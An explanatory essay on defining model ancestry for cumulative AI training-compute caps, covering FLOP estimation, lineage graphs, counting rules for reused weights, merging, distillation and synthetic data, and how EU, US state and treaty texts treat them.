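# Defining model ancestry for cumulative caps on AI training compute

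## Why a cumulative compute cap needs a rule about ancestry

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to produce an AI model. More of it generally yields more capable models, and developers can estimate it before a training run starts. Both facts make it attractive to people who want to limit AI capabilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that proposes an international halt to the development of superintelligence, would prefer to limit capabilities directly. But according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, nobody knows what a model can do until after its training, when a dangerous model would already exist.

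A cumulative cap limits the compute used to train a model plus the compute it inherits from earlier models. Developers routinely build new models from old ones by reusing an older model's weights, averaging several models together, or using an older model to generate training text. The cap therefore needs a rule that defines which earlier models count as ancestors and how much of their compute passes down, because otherwise the total is undefined.

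No global cap on training compute is in force, though treaty drafts propose one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published MIRI's draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, where they conceded that the political will for it did not yet exist. Existing laws use compute only to trigger duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model built using more than 1e25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) is as capable as the most advanced models, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Its developer must then evaluate the model, track serious incidents and secure it against attack, but may keep training.

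### Counting the operations in a training run

A language model consists largely of weights, which are numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Large models have billions of them. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model predicts each next token in a stretch of text, a computation called the forward pass. The training program compares each prediction with the actual next token, then works back through the network to calculate how a small change in each weight would have changed the error. This second computation is the backward pass. The program then shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error and moves on to more text.

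The unit of account is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers as computers store them. In the forward pass each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with P weights spends about 2P FLOP on a token. The backward pass costs about twice as much. As *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, explains, the program has to compute two sets of derivatives, one for the weights and one for the intermediate values that pass between layers, and each set costs about as much as a forward pass. That makes 6P per token in all. For D tokens:

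- training compute ≈ 6 × P × D
- compute for running a finished model ≈ 2 × P × D

The approximation appears in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). It leaves out the computation that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once. This computation is small when the model's internal width exceeds a twelfth of the text length in tokens, and the GPT-3 paper estimates it at typically under 10% of total compute for the models it covers. For models that use only some of their weights on each token, P should include only the active ones.

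The European Commission (2025) uses the same formula in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. In one of its examples, a model with 3.8 billion weights and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to about 7.5e22 FLOP. In another, a model trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion, since each repetition takes as much compute as the first pass. The guidelines also allow a count from the hardware, which multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. An image model that took 200,000 chip-hours, at a peak of 300 trillion FLOP per second and half utilisation, comes to about 1e23 FLOP. The hardware count matters for enforcement because an inspector can make it without knowing anything about the model's design.

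### How a chain of runs gets round a cap on single runs

Suppose a plain cap limits any single training run to 1e24 FLOP, the same figure as the main limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. (The draft also has a lower limit for further training of an existing model.) A developer wants to train a model with 50 billion weights on 9 trillion tokens. By the formula, this requires 2.7e24 FLOP, so the cap forbids it.

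The developer therefore trains on the first 3 trillion tokens and stops. A second run starts from the saved weights and trains on the next 3 trillion, and a third run does the same. Each run uses 9e23 FLOP and stays under the cap, but training the final model has taken 2.7e24 FLOP in total. If the developer also saves the training program's internal state between runs, the three legal runs can perform the same operations in the same order as the one illegal run, with two pauses added.

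*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes a version of this manoeuvre under laws that use compute as a trigger. A developer who owns a model below the threshold and wants a better one can train a new model from scratch and exceed the threshold, or keep training the old model on general-purpose data, using an amount of compute that falls below the threshold if it is counted separately from the original training.

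A cumulative cap closes this route. After the first run the developer has 1e23 FLOP left, and the second run must stop when it has used them. But this works only if someone knows that the second run began from the first run's weights. A rule that counted only reused weights would also not cover a variant in which the developer uses 9e23 FLOP to train one model, then trains a second from random weights to imitate the first. The second model benefits from the first model's compute, even though that compute is not part of its own run.

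### The lineage graph

Adding up inherited compute requires a map of what came from what. The natural form is a graph whose nodes are datasets and checkpoints (a checkpoint is a model's weights as saved at one moment). An arrow runs from one node to another when the first was used to make the second. Arrows therefore run from a checkpoint to a later checkpoint when a run starts from saved weights, from a checkpoint to a dataset when the model wrote the text, and from a dataset to a checkpoint when a run trained on it. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) describes model production in much the same way, with datasets going into the training stage and checkpoints coming out. A checkpoint's lineage is the checkpoint itself and all the earlier checkpoints that count as its ancestors. Its compute record is the running total of its own and inherited FLOP.

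Datasets need nodes of their own because a developer can train on a model's output without running that model. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a 32-billion-weight coding model from Meta, lists the outside models whose output went into training. Meta's team ran some of them to produce data, including a Llama 3 model and two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The team did not need to run DeepSeek-R1, because its worked solutions came from two existing datasets, OpenMathReasoning and OpenCodeReasoning.

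The choice of checkpoints over named models is less obvious, since laws and news reports refer to models by name. Suppose a company trains a base model called V, trains a reasoning model, R, starting from V's weights, and then uses R's answers to train the finished version of V. On a graph of names, V and R are each other's ancestors. If each inherits the other's total in full, V's total equals V's own compute plus R's own compute plus V's total, which is impossible because both used some compute. A graph of checkpoints lists the base V and the finished V separately, with R and its answers between them. Training can only use weights and text that already exist, so every arrow points forward in time and there can be no loops. At least the last step in the example, training V on R's answers, has a real counterpart. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and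 Schreier, 2025) reports that DeepSeek produced its V3 model partly by distilling R1, its reasoning model.

Model names are also too imprecise for adding up compute. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) documents a family of models that its developers grew in stages from 2 billion to 120 billion weights. While the 5-billion-weight model was still in training, they took its checkpoint at step 88,981 to test ways of enlarging it. They then continued the run to step 101,000 and grew the 9-billion-weight model from that checkpoint. The two checkpoints share a name but took different amounts of compute to train. Similarly, the released 120-billion-weight model is a checkpoint from step 5,161 of a run that continued to step 5,184.

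Some developers already keep records of this kind for their own purposes. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes software that compares where a fine-tuning run loaded its weights from with where an earlier run saved them. The software records a link if the two locations match and marks the parent as missing if they don't. This is good evidence that a developer can maintain a lineage graph with little effort, though an outsider would still have to trust the developer's files.

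### Five links and three ways to count an ancestor

Five kinds of link between models matter for a cap. Initialisation from earlier weights starts a new model with some or all of an older checkpoint's weights instead of random numbers. Continued pretraining trains an existing model further on a large general body of data, as in the three-run example. Weight merging combines the weights of several models into one model, by averaging or another method. Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher model's predicted probabilities for each possible next token. Training on synthetic data uses finished text that another model wrote.

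Usage varies on the last two. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, treats both as forms of distillation, one using the teacher's output predictions and the other using its text. For a cap they need separate names, because text can be passed on after it is generated and reach a student that never had access to the teacher.

For each link, a rule can add all of an ancestor's compute to the descendant's record (full counting), a part of it (fractional counting) or none (zero counting). Let C(m) be the FLOP spent on checkpoint m itself since its nearest ancestor. The record of m is then

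record(m) = C(m) + the sum, over all ancestors a, of s(a) × C(a)

where each ancestor enters once and its share s(a) is 1 under full counting, 0 under zero counting and something in between under fractional counting. Applied to the last of the three runs above, full counting gives 2.7e24 FLOP, a share of one half gives 1.8e24, and zero counting gives 9e23. Zero counting of reused weights therefore turns a cumulative cap back into a cap on single runs.

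Teachers need a further distinction. Generation compute is what the teacher spends running, to produce predictions or text for the student. Teacher-training compute is what went into the teacher earlier. Suppose a teacher that predates the cap has 200 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens, for 1.2e25 FLOP. It processes 1 trillion tokens for a student, which costs 4e23. The student has 10 billion weights and trains on those tokens for 6e22. Whether the student is legal under a cumulative cap of 1e24 depends entirely on the counting rule:

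| What counts besides the student's own training | Student's record (FLOP) | Against a cap of 1e24 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6e22 | below |
| Generation compute | 4.6e23 | below |
| Generation compute and a tenth of teacher-training compute | 1.66e24 | above |
| Generation compute and all teacher-training compute | 1.25e25 | above |

Researchers use the same method when they budget for distillation. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) applies two weights between 0 and 1 to the teacher's compute, one for running it and one for pretraining it, and sets the second to 0 when the teacher already exists. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026), which measures energy instead of FLOP, divides the one-time energy used to generate a teacher's outputs among the N students that use them. These are sensible ways to decide whether distillation is worthwhile, but using them in a cap requires further argument,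 because a student is no less capable when its teacher already existed or has other students.

### What a good rule has to do

Casper and colleagues want an accounting standard that limits gaming, that companies and jurisdictions can apply consistently, and that does not discourage work to reduce risk. A cap used as a proxy for a limit on capability also needs a compute count that tracks capability.

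Training compute can only roughly track capability. Better algorithms and data produce stronger models from fewer FLOP, and MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. A rule about ancestry can't fix that, but it can avoid adding errors in either direction. The student in the table may perform far better than other models trained with 6e22 FLOP, so counting none of its teacher's compute would understate its capability. But a model that took only a few thousand sentences from a very large teacher gains few of the teacher's abilities, and counting all of the teacher's compute would overstate its capability by treating it the same as the student in the table.

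A rule must also resist evasion by developers who know how it works. Besides splitting a run, a developer could publish a partly trained model and then resume training it without counting the earlier compute, if the rule exempts public resources. Casper and colleagues, who favour that exemption, suggest withholding it when the developer released the resource recently, for example within the previous six months. They also treat companies in a formal partnership as a single developer, so that partners cannot pass a checkpoint along and each start counting from zero, but companies with an informal understanding could still do so.

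Inspectors also need to be able to check the links between models. By monitoring chips, they can establish how much compute a run used, but they cannot tell from that figure alone which weights the run started from or which model wrote the training text. If the rule depends on a link that no inspector can establish, it will fully constrain only the developers who report that link honestly.

Lastly, the rule should not forbid harmless work, as full counting would. According to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 1e24 FLOP by mid-2025. A strict cumulative cap at that level would forbid any further training of those models, including training them to refuse criminal requests. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, and at the end of 2024 they found more than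 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models on the sharing site Hugging Face. An exemption for small additions would allow nearly all such fine-tuning. But the additions would have to be totaled from one checkpoint to the next, or a developer could repeat the three-run trick with a hundred small runs.

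## What existing rules and treaty proposals count

Lawmakers and regulators have already had to define cumulative compute for purposes other than capping it. The definitions differ in legal force. The EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 bind the companies they cover. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act are not binding, nor is a study that outside experts wrote for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), and the treaty texts are only proposals.

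### The EU AI Act and its recital

Article 51 of the AI Act bases its presumption of high capability on the "cumulative amount of computation" used to train a model, but does not define "cumulative". The explanation is in recital 111, one of the numbered paragraphs before the articles, and also appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The total covers activities and methods meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but recitals create no duties of their own.

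Under the recital, compute from successive stages of training on one model adds up. Running a teacher model to write training text also counts, since the recital lists synthetic data generation. Whether the teacher's own earlier training counts depends on how broadly "activities and methods" is read, which the recital does not specify. The recital does not mention merging, distillation or weights taken from another company's model.

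### The draft of April 2025

The Commission's first interpretation appeared in the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, a working document open for comment from 22 April to 22 May 2025. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose models.

The AI Office read the recital as covering training itself and work that feeds directly into it, such as generating synthetic data. It counted fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its own attempts, as training. The draft left out research, prototypes and small test runs before the main pretraining run, along with methods that improve a finished model only while it is running.

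The draft required developers who combined several smaller models, or started from existing weights, to also count the compute used to train the original models. The AI Office's example of a combination was a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only some of the model's component networks.

The AI Office found the compute used for synthetic data harder to count. A developer who buys a dataset, or generates one with another company's model, may be unable to calculate the FLOP used to produce it. The dataset's maker may have generated many answers for each one it kept, and the buyer may not know how many. The AI Office therefore proposed to accept reasonable estimates if developers documented their method. It made no exception for public datasets, and its section on cumulative compute contained no rule on distillation.

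### The final guidelines of July 2025

The Commission approved the final guidelines on 18 July 2025. (Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a legal update, lists guidelines on the same subject under 18 July 2026. The year is probably an error, since the day and month match, but the guidelines may have been revised on that date.) Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines and has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

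Paragraph 118 gives "training compute" two meanings. To decide whether a model is general-purpose, for which the indicative threshold is 1e23 FLOP, a developer counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's weights. To decide whether the model crosses the 1e25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk, the developer counts the cumulative total. Suppose the student in the earlier example used 6e22 FLOP for its own training, and its teacher used 4e23 FLOP to write the text. The student's figure is 6e22 for the first test and, if the text is private, 4.6e23 for the second. It falls below both thresholds, although the cumulative figure would have exceeded the first.

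Under the general rule in paragraph 119, developers should count toward the cumulative total all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The European Commission considers a complete list of what counts impossible because training methods change too quickly. Paragraphs 120 to 122 apply the rule to particular cases, which cover most of the links in a model's lineage.

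If synthetic data is not publicly accessible, the developer must count the forward passes that generated it, including those for discarded samples. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. All 100 count, because the developer needed them to find the best 10. If the developer in the earlier example keeps only one token in ten, the teacher model must generate 10 trillion tokens to supply the same training set, which takes 4e24 FLOP instead of 4e23.

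The compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data does not count, because such data may be indistinguishable from other public data. This differs clearly from the April draft. For its coding model CWM, Meta would not have to count the compute used to generate DeepSeek-R1's published solutions, but it would have to count the compute it used to run other models itself if it kept their output private. The exception resembles the one that Casper, Bailey and Schreier favour for public resources, but paragraph 122 lacks their safeguard against recent releases, so a developer could publish a dataset the day before training on it and still use the exception.

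The compute used to generate discarded samples counts if the batch yielded training data, but not if an experiment in generating synthetic data failed entirely and the developer discarded its results.

Under paragraph 121, a developer who merges or averages weights, or initialises a model with existing ones, must count in full the compute used to train those weights, whichever company trained them. The paragraph has no instruction for merged models that share an ancestor, so a developer could read it as requiring the shared ancestor's compute to be counted once or several times.

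**Distillation.** Paragraph 122 lets developers exclude the compute used to train the teacher ("parent model(s) used in distillation"). The exclusion does not cover the compute used to run the teacher to produce predictions for the student. That compute contributes to the student's capabilities, so it counts under the general rule in paragraph 119, though the guidelines contain no example of it.

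The exclusion applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". This probably means that when a model serves as its own teacher, its training compute is not counted a second time. Read literally, the phrase would exclude that compute altogether, but the compute updated the model's own weights and must count under paragraph 119.

The guidelines do not define distillation, so it is unclear whether paragraph 122 excludes the compute used to train a model that wrote text for the student. It does if the Commission uses the word in its broad sense, which includes synthetic data. If the Commission uses the word narrowly, that compute is neither on the list of exclusions nor part of the compute that developers are to add under paragraph 120. Paragraph 120 mentions only forward passes, which suggests that the Commission did not intend to count more.

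Developers may also leave out evaluations and other purely diagnostic work, and research that improves the model only through what people learn from it. They may leave out the training of auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. Recomputing intermediate values to save memory does not count either.

The Commission also loosened the accuracy standard. The April draft presumed an approximation valid if it changed the result by less than 5%. Under the final text, developers may use any method they believe to be accurate within 30%, if they document their assumptions and uncertainty. They must estimate the cumulative total before the main pretraining run. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep monitoring the total throughout the model's life, including after release.

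### Whether a distilled model inherits its teacher's status

Some lawyers have read the guidelines differently. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, says that the count for a distilled or quantised variant includes the FLOP used to create the original model. Quantising a model means storing its weights with fewer digits to make it smaller and cheaper to run. The post concludes that such a variant is still a general-purpose model if the original was one.

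This reading is sensible for quantised models. Their weights are rounded copies of the original's, so the compute that trained the original also produced the copy, and paragraph 121 already requires developers to count the compute behind existing weights that they build into a model. The reading conflicts with the text for distilled models, because paragraph 122 excludes the teacher's training from the cumulative total. The test for a general-purpose model also excludes it, because that test uses the narrower count, which covers only compute that updates the model's own weights.

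The post's conclusion may still be right in some cases, for a reason unrelated to adding up FLOP. In paragraph 23 the Commission observes that developers produce models through distillation, quantisation and merging, which makes it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. It therefore treats everything a developer does downstream of a large pretraining run as part of the life of the same model, "rather than giving rise to new models". If a company distils its own large model into a small one, the Commission could regard the two as one model with one set of duties. It is unclear whether it would do so if the small model started from random weights, because that model would contain none of the original run's weights.

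In the April draft, the AI Office proposed that a developer's further work on its own model should create a distinct model once it used more than a third of the compute that defines the relevant threshold. The Commission dropped that test for a developer's own models but kept a one-third rule for companies that modify someone else's.

A cumulative cap could not easily adopt paragraph 23's approach of treating a family of models as one model. That approach makes sense when the consequence is a shared duty to assess risk. But a cap requires a compute total for each checkpoint, and the guidelines include no way to give two checkpoints of the same legal model different totals.

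### The study for the Joint Research Centre

The most detailed accounting rules are in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), which Erben, Negele and colleagues wrote as external experts for the JRC. The paper does not represent the Commission's views, and it differs from the final guidelines in how it treats synthetic data and some uses of old weights.

They begin by counting any computation that directly contributes to updating the weights of the final model. For doubtful cases they ask two questions:

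1. Does the computation directly update the final model's weights?
2. Does it create inputs specific to the model, which depend on the model's current state?

If the answer to either question is yes, the computation counts. The second question is about reusability. A developer can sell an ordinary dataset or use it to train a different model, so Erben and colleagues treat the computation used to make it as separate from any one model's total. Computation used to make data that is useful only to the model in training counts toward that model's total.

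Erben and colleagues illustrate the second question with AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing a move by searching through possible continuations took about 5.4e13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 1e11 FLOP. Leaving out the search would therefore miss more than 99% of the compute. They include it because the positions came from the program's play at that moment and would lose much of their value for training another model.

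Their second case is direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on pairs of better and worse answers. The developer collects answers from several models, has another model grade them, and forms the pairs. A frozen copy of the model, taken before this stage, then calculates the probability of each answer, and training compares those probabilities with the current model's. Erben and colleagues exclude the compute for writing and grading the answers, since other developers could use the same pairs. They include the frozen copy's calculations because the resulting probabilities are useful only for training this model. For Tülu 405B, an openly documented model from the research institute AllenAI, they estimate that those calculations and the training took about 5e20 FLOP in total, compared with 4e25 for the original model.

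By the same principle, they would exclude all compute behind synthetic data, both for training the model that wrote the text and for running it. They add that an auditor would struggle to find synthetic text in a dataset or to guess which model wrote it. They acknowledge that recital 111 includes synthetic data generation in what counts, so this recommendation departs from the Act's own explanation as well as from the later guidelines.

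For distillation, Erben and colleagues would count running the teacher but not training it, if the teacher is frozen. If two models train each other, they would count the training of both. This matches the Commission's guidelines but fits Erben and colleagues' own test poorly. A frozen teacher's predictions on a fixed text do not depend on the student's current state, so a developer could store them and use them for several students. By the test's second question, these predictions look like reusable data. Erben and colleagues seem aware of the difficulty, since their annex lists distillation among the problems that still need special treatment.

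Their rules for old weights depend on how a developer combines them. If a developer merges models into a single set of weights, the compute used to train any shared base counts once, and the compute unique to each model is added. Suppose two models start from a base that took 5e24 FLOP, and each receives another 1e24 FLOP of specialised training. The merged model's total is 7e24 FLOP, whereas adding the two full histories would give 1.2e25 FLOP.

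But if a developer uses old models as the starting point for a mixture of experts, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest. Ten models of 1e25 FLOP each would add 1e25 FLOP to the new model's total, whereas averaging the same ten would produce a total of 1e26 if they had no common base. They justify the lower figure by arguing that such a combination mostly draws on abilities its parts already have. They concede that a developer could exploit the rule to hide compute, and suggest that regulators go back to adding up the compute of all the models if this happens. The Commission's final text does not include this discount.

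The study also exempts developers from tracking operations in detail if these together use less than 20% of total compute, unless the regulator asks. Most fine-tuning would qualify, including a stage for Meta's largest Llama 3 model that Erben and colleagues put at about 3.5e23 FLOP. The exemption suits a threshold that a model crosses once. Under a cumulative cap, however, five successive runs that each added 15% to the true total would double it, and the recorded total would stay the same if nobody added up the small amounts.

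To catch mistakes, they want developers to estimate compute twice, once from the hardware and once from the number of weights and tokens, and average the results. The main text uses the geometric mean, but the annex uses the harmonic mean. They found that the two estimates typically differ by a factor of 1.4. At that gap, the choice of mean changes the result by less than 2%.

Much of this builds on 2024 guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium. Erben and colleagues describe the guidance as a consensus among several leading developers and a useful baseline, but say it needs additions before it can define a cumulative total.

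### Two American state laws

California's Senate Bill 53, a binding law signed in 2025, requires developers of models trained with more than 1e26 operations to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to a preceding model. For reused weights, this amounts to full counting. The definition does not mention merging, distillation or synthetic data.

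The New York legislature's 2025 text of the RAISE Act covered a model if its training used more than 1e26 operations and cost over $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from such a model, if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million. The text defined distillation to include training on a larger model's output, so it covered training on synthetic data too.

Under this clause, a student model inherited its teacher's legal status but not its FLOP, and a regulator needed to establish only the link between the two models and the student's cost. The clause applied only to students of models that were themselves above the main threshold, so a student's student would not have been covered. New York amended the Act in 2026, so the clause is better read as an example of drafting than as the law in force.

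### Treaty proposals

Article IV of the draft agreement that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published for MIRI limits each training run to 1e24 FLOP and each post-training run to 1e23, where post-training means training a model that has already been through its main training run. A developer who resumes training from an old checkpoint therefore faces a limit one-tenth as high as one who starts afresh. This restricts the three-run manoeuvre without adding up the compute of earlier runs, because the second and third runs in that example used 9e23 FLOP each, nine times the post-training limit.

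Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, goes furthest in counting ancestors. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he proposes a cap on the compute used to train a model and explains in a technical appendix how to calculate it. He counts every computation that could have affected the model, including the preparation of its data. If an earlier AI model produced some of that data, he traces that model's history too, so a teacher's training counts in full. The student in the earlier example has a cumulative total of about 1.25e25 FLOP under Aguirre's method, compared with 4.6e23 under the Commission's guidelines.

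### The texts side by side

The table covers only texts that define a compute total for a model, so it omits MIRI's draft, which limits training runs, and New York's clause, which transfers legal status from one model to another. "Full" and "zero" stand for full and zero counting.

| Link | AI Act, recital 111 | EU draft, April 2025 | EU guidelines, July 2025 | JRC study, 2025 | California SB 53 | Aguirre's appendix |
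|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | explains a binding law | none | not binding, guides enforcement | none | binding | proposal |
| Initialisation from earlier weights | not stated | full | full | full for one source; largest only for a mixture of experts | full, for modifications of an earlier model | full |
| Continued pretraining | full | full | full | full | full | full |
| Weight merging | not stated | full | full | full, shared base once | not stated | full |
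| Distillation: running the teacher | not stated | not stated | full, by the general rule | full | not stated | full |
| Distillation: training the teacher | not stated | not stated | zero | zero | not stated | full |
| Synthetic data: generating the text | full | full, estimates allowed | full if private, zero if public | zero | not stated | full |
| Synthetic data: training the model that wrote it | not stated | not stated | not stated | zero | not stated | full |

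## Reused weights: initialisation, continued pretraining and resized models

Reused weights are the clearest link between two models. What a training run achieves, it stores in the weights, so a developer who starts from a saved checkpoint has all of it from the beginning. Before the first new training step, the child and the parent are the same model. The natural rule is therefore full counting:

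record(child) = record(parent) + new compute

By the 6PD formula, a model with 20 billion weights trained on 5 trillion tokens has a record of 6e23 FLOP. Training it on 2 trillion more tokens adds 2.4e23, for a total of 8.4e23. Under a cap of 1e24, 1.6e23 FLOP remain, enough for about 1.3 trillion further tokens. The parent's record already includes its ancestors' compute, so the child's developer needs only that one number from the parent, however many ancestors the parent has.

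### What the parent's training is worth to the child

The rule treats a FLOP spent on the parent as equal to a FLOP spent on the child. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, tested something close to this in more than 450 training runs on models of 15 million to 1 billion weights. They first trained each model on web text. They then either continued on computer code or mathematical text, or enlarged the model and continued on web text. The outcome they measured was the loss, the model's average error in predicting text it had not seen. This formula fitted their results best:

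loss = A × D1^(−α1) × D2^(−α2 + α3 log D1) + E

D1 and D2 are the numbers of tokens in the first and second stages, E is the part of the loss that training cannot remove, and the other letters are positive constants. A larger D1 means the parent trained for longer, which lowers the child's loss at the start of the second stage. But D1 also appears in the exponent of D2, so the longer the parent trained, the less each new token helps.

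Full counting will therefore somewhat overstate the capability of a child whose parent had already trained for a very long time. This error is tolerable under a cap because the developer can avoid it by starting again from random weights, which carry no inherited compute. An undercount would be worse because developers would look for ways to exploit it.

### Reinforcement learning and adapters

A model trained by reinforcement learning from a base model inherits the base model's full record. The reinforcement learning adds about 2P FLOP for each token the model generates in its attempts and 6P for each token it trains on. Suppose the 20-billion-weight model generates 1 trillion tokens of attempts and trains on a tenth of them. Generation takes 4e22 FLOP and training takes 1.2e22, so counting only the weight updates would miss more than three quarters of the new compute.

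Adapters are small sets of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the original weights frozen. An adapter can have less than a hundredth as many weights as the model it modifies, but training it doesn't reduce compute by nearly as much. Every token still passes forward through the whole model, and the training program works back through it to reach the adapter. The program skips only the derivatives for the frozen weights, which reduces compute from about 6P to about 4P FLOP per token. For an adapter of 100 million weights on the 20-billion-weight model, training on 10 billion tokens takes about 8e20 FLOP. A developer who counted only the adapter's weights in the 6PD formula would report 6e18 FLOP, too little by a factor of more than 100.

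An adapter does nothing without its base model, so the compute record should cover the two together. Otherwise a developer could train an adapter with 1e23 on a base model with a record of 9.5e23, then distribute the two files separately. Each file would be below a cap of 1e24, but together they would form a model at 1.05e24.

### Models enlarged from smaller ones

A developer can also build a large model out of a smaller one. Liew and Kato did this in two ways. Stacking makes the network deeper by placing copies of the existing layers on top. Width expansion adds units to each layer, with starting values chosen so that the enlarged model initially behaves like the small one. Both methods carry over the parent's weights, and the new model should also inherit the parent's whole record. Developers use such methods on large models too, including the family that grew from 2 billion to 120 billion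 weights.

The formula has to be applied to each training stage separately, because the model's size changes between stages. Suppose a developer trains a 10-billion-weight model on 2 trillion tokens, using 1.2e23 FLOP, then doubles it to 20 billion weights and trains it on 3 trillion more, using 3.6e23. The record is the sum, 4.8e23 FLOP. An inspector who knew only the final size and the total of 5 trillion tokens would calculate 6e23, which is 25% too high.

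A harder problem is that enlarging a model may save more compute than was used to train its parent. Pistillo and Villalobos collect published savings of 20% to 76% compared with training a model of the same size from scratch. In one comparison they reproduce, models grown from a smaller one reached the same performance with about half the compute, and training the small model took 1% of the total. At that rate, a model that would need 1e24 FLOP from scratch would be recorded at about 5e23 FLOP if grown, even with its parent's compute counted in full.

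Their remedy is to lower the threshold for enlarged models. For a threshold of 1e26 FLOP, they suggest 5e25, or 2e25 to be cautious. With a cap of 1e24 FLOP, the same proportions would limit enlarged models to 5e23 or 2e23.

The evidence is too uneven to support a fixed discount. One method, Mango, saved 39.2% on one language model, 59.9% on another and 76.4%, the top of the range, on an image-recognition model. Another method, LiGO, saved 44.7% on BERT-Base and 22.5% on GPT-2 Medium, language models from 2018 and 2019 that are tiny by current standards.

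The saving can also disappear. Liew and Kato compared a model grown from 0.5 billion to 1 billion weights with a 1-billion-weight model trained from scratch. The grown model received as many tokens after its enlargement as the other model received in total. The grown model was ahead in shorter runs, but the model trained from scratch overtook it in longer ones, even though the grown model also had its parent's compute behind it. This result rests partly on fitted curves. The formula also predicts that, after enough further training, a grown model with a longer-trained parent will fall behind one with a shorter-trained parent. Liew and Kato looked for that reversal in runs of up to about 2,000 tokens per weight, but the results were too noisy to show whether it happens.

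It is better to count the parent's training compute in full, without a multiplier. Enlarging a trained model is a more efficient way to train, like using a better algorithm, and whoever sets the cap has to allow for efficient training anyway.

### Mixtures of experts, pruned models and single components

A developer turns a dense model, which uses all its weights on every token, into a mixture of experts by copying some of its layers several times and adding a small network that chooses which copies process each token. The copies start out identical and diverge during further training. Since they all come from one training run, the parent's compute should count once. Counting it for each of eight copies would raise the recorded figure from 6e23 to 4.8e24. In earlier work with a colleague, Liew and Kato found that converted models follow a similar law to the one above, so there is little reason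 to treat them differently from other enlarged models. If the experts come from different models, the child has several parents and the rules for merging apply.

Pruning removes weights that contribute little. The pruned model should inherit its parent's whole record, because training set the value of each remaining weight while the removed weights were still present. If the record shrank in proportion to the weights removed, developers could easily reduce it. For example, they could remove a tenth of the weights from a model with a record of 1e24 FLOP, with little effect on its performance, and free up 1e23 FLOP for further training. For this reason, no operation on a checkpoint should reduce its record. Heavy pruning can badly damage a model and leave its record too high for what it can do, but its developer can train a new model from scratch. Developers often repair a pruned model by training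 it to imitate the original. The original is then both the source of the weights and the teacher, but it is still one ancestor, so it counts once.

Full counting is hardest to defend when a developer reuses a single component. Many models that accept pictures have an image encoder, a separate network that converts a picture into numbers the language model can process. If a developer trained the encoder separately, its record is added to the total. An encoder with 1 billion weights trained on 2 trillion image tokens has a record of 1.2e22 FLOP, which raises the 20-billion-weight model's total from 6e23 to 6.12e23 FLOP.

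But suppose the developer cuts the encoder out of a finished model that took 1.2e25 FLOP, most of it spent on the language network. Full counting would give the child a record of at least 1.2e25 FLOP, although it contains none of the language network's weights. A fairer count would include the encoder's original training and the operations performed in its layers during the joint run. That count would still be incomplete, because the language network's errors helped to shape the encoder. This exception to full counting should apply only if the child keeps no part of the parent's language network. Otherwise, a developer could keep nine tenths of a language model and call it a component.

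### How small a change can go uncounted

Some fine-tuning takes less than 0.01% of the original training compute, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. Checking every such change would be impractical, so regulators and researchers have tried to define which changes are too small to matter.

The European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model as the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. The company then has legal duties of its own, which mostly cover the modification. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on a given amount of data takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed threshold would treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size. Few modifications currently reach the threshold, which the law firm Slaughter and May describes as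 "quite high".

A modifier who neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute must use a fallback threshold of a third of 1e25 FLOP if the original is classed as a systemic-risk model, and a third of 1e23 FLOP otherwise. For an original trained with 9e24 FLOP and without that classification, the threshold based on its actual compute would be 3e24 FLOP, but the fallback is about 3.3e22 FLOP, 90 times lower. A cumulative cap could also use a pessimistic default when a parent's record is missing, which would give the child's developer a reason to obtain the record.

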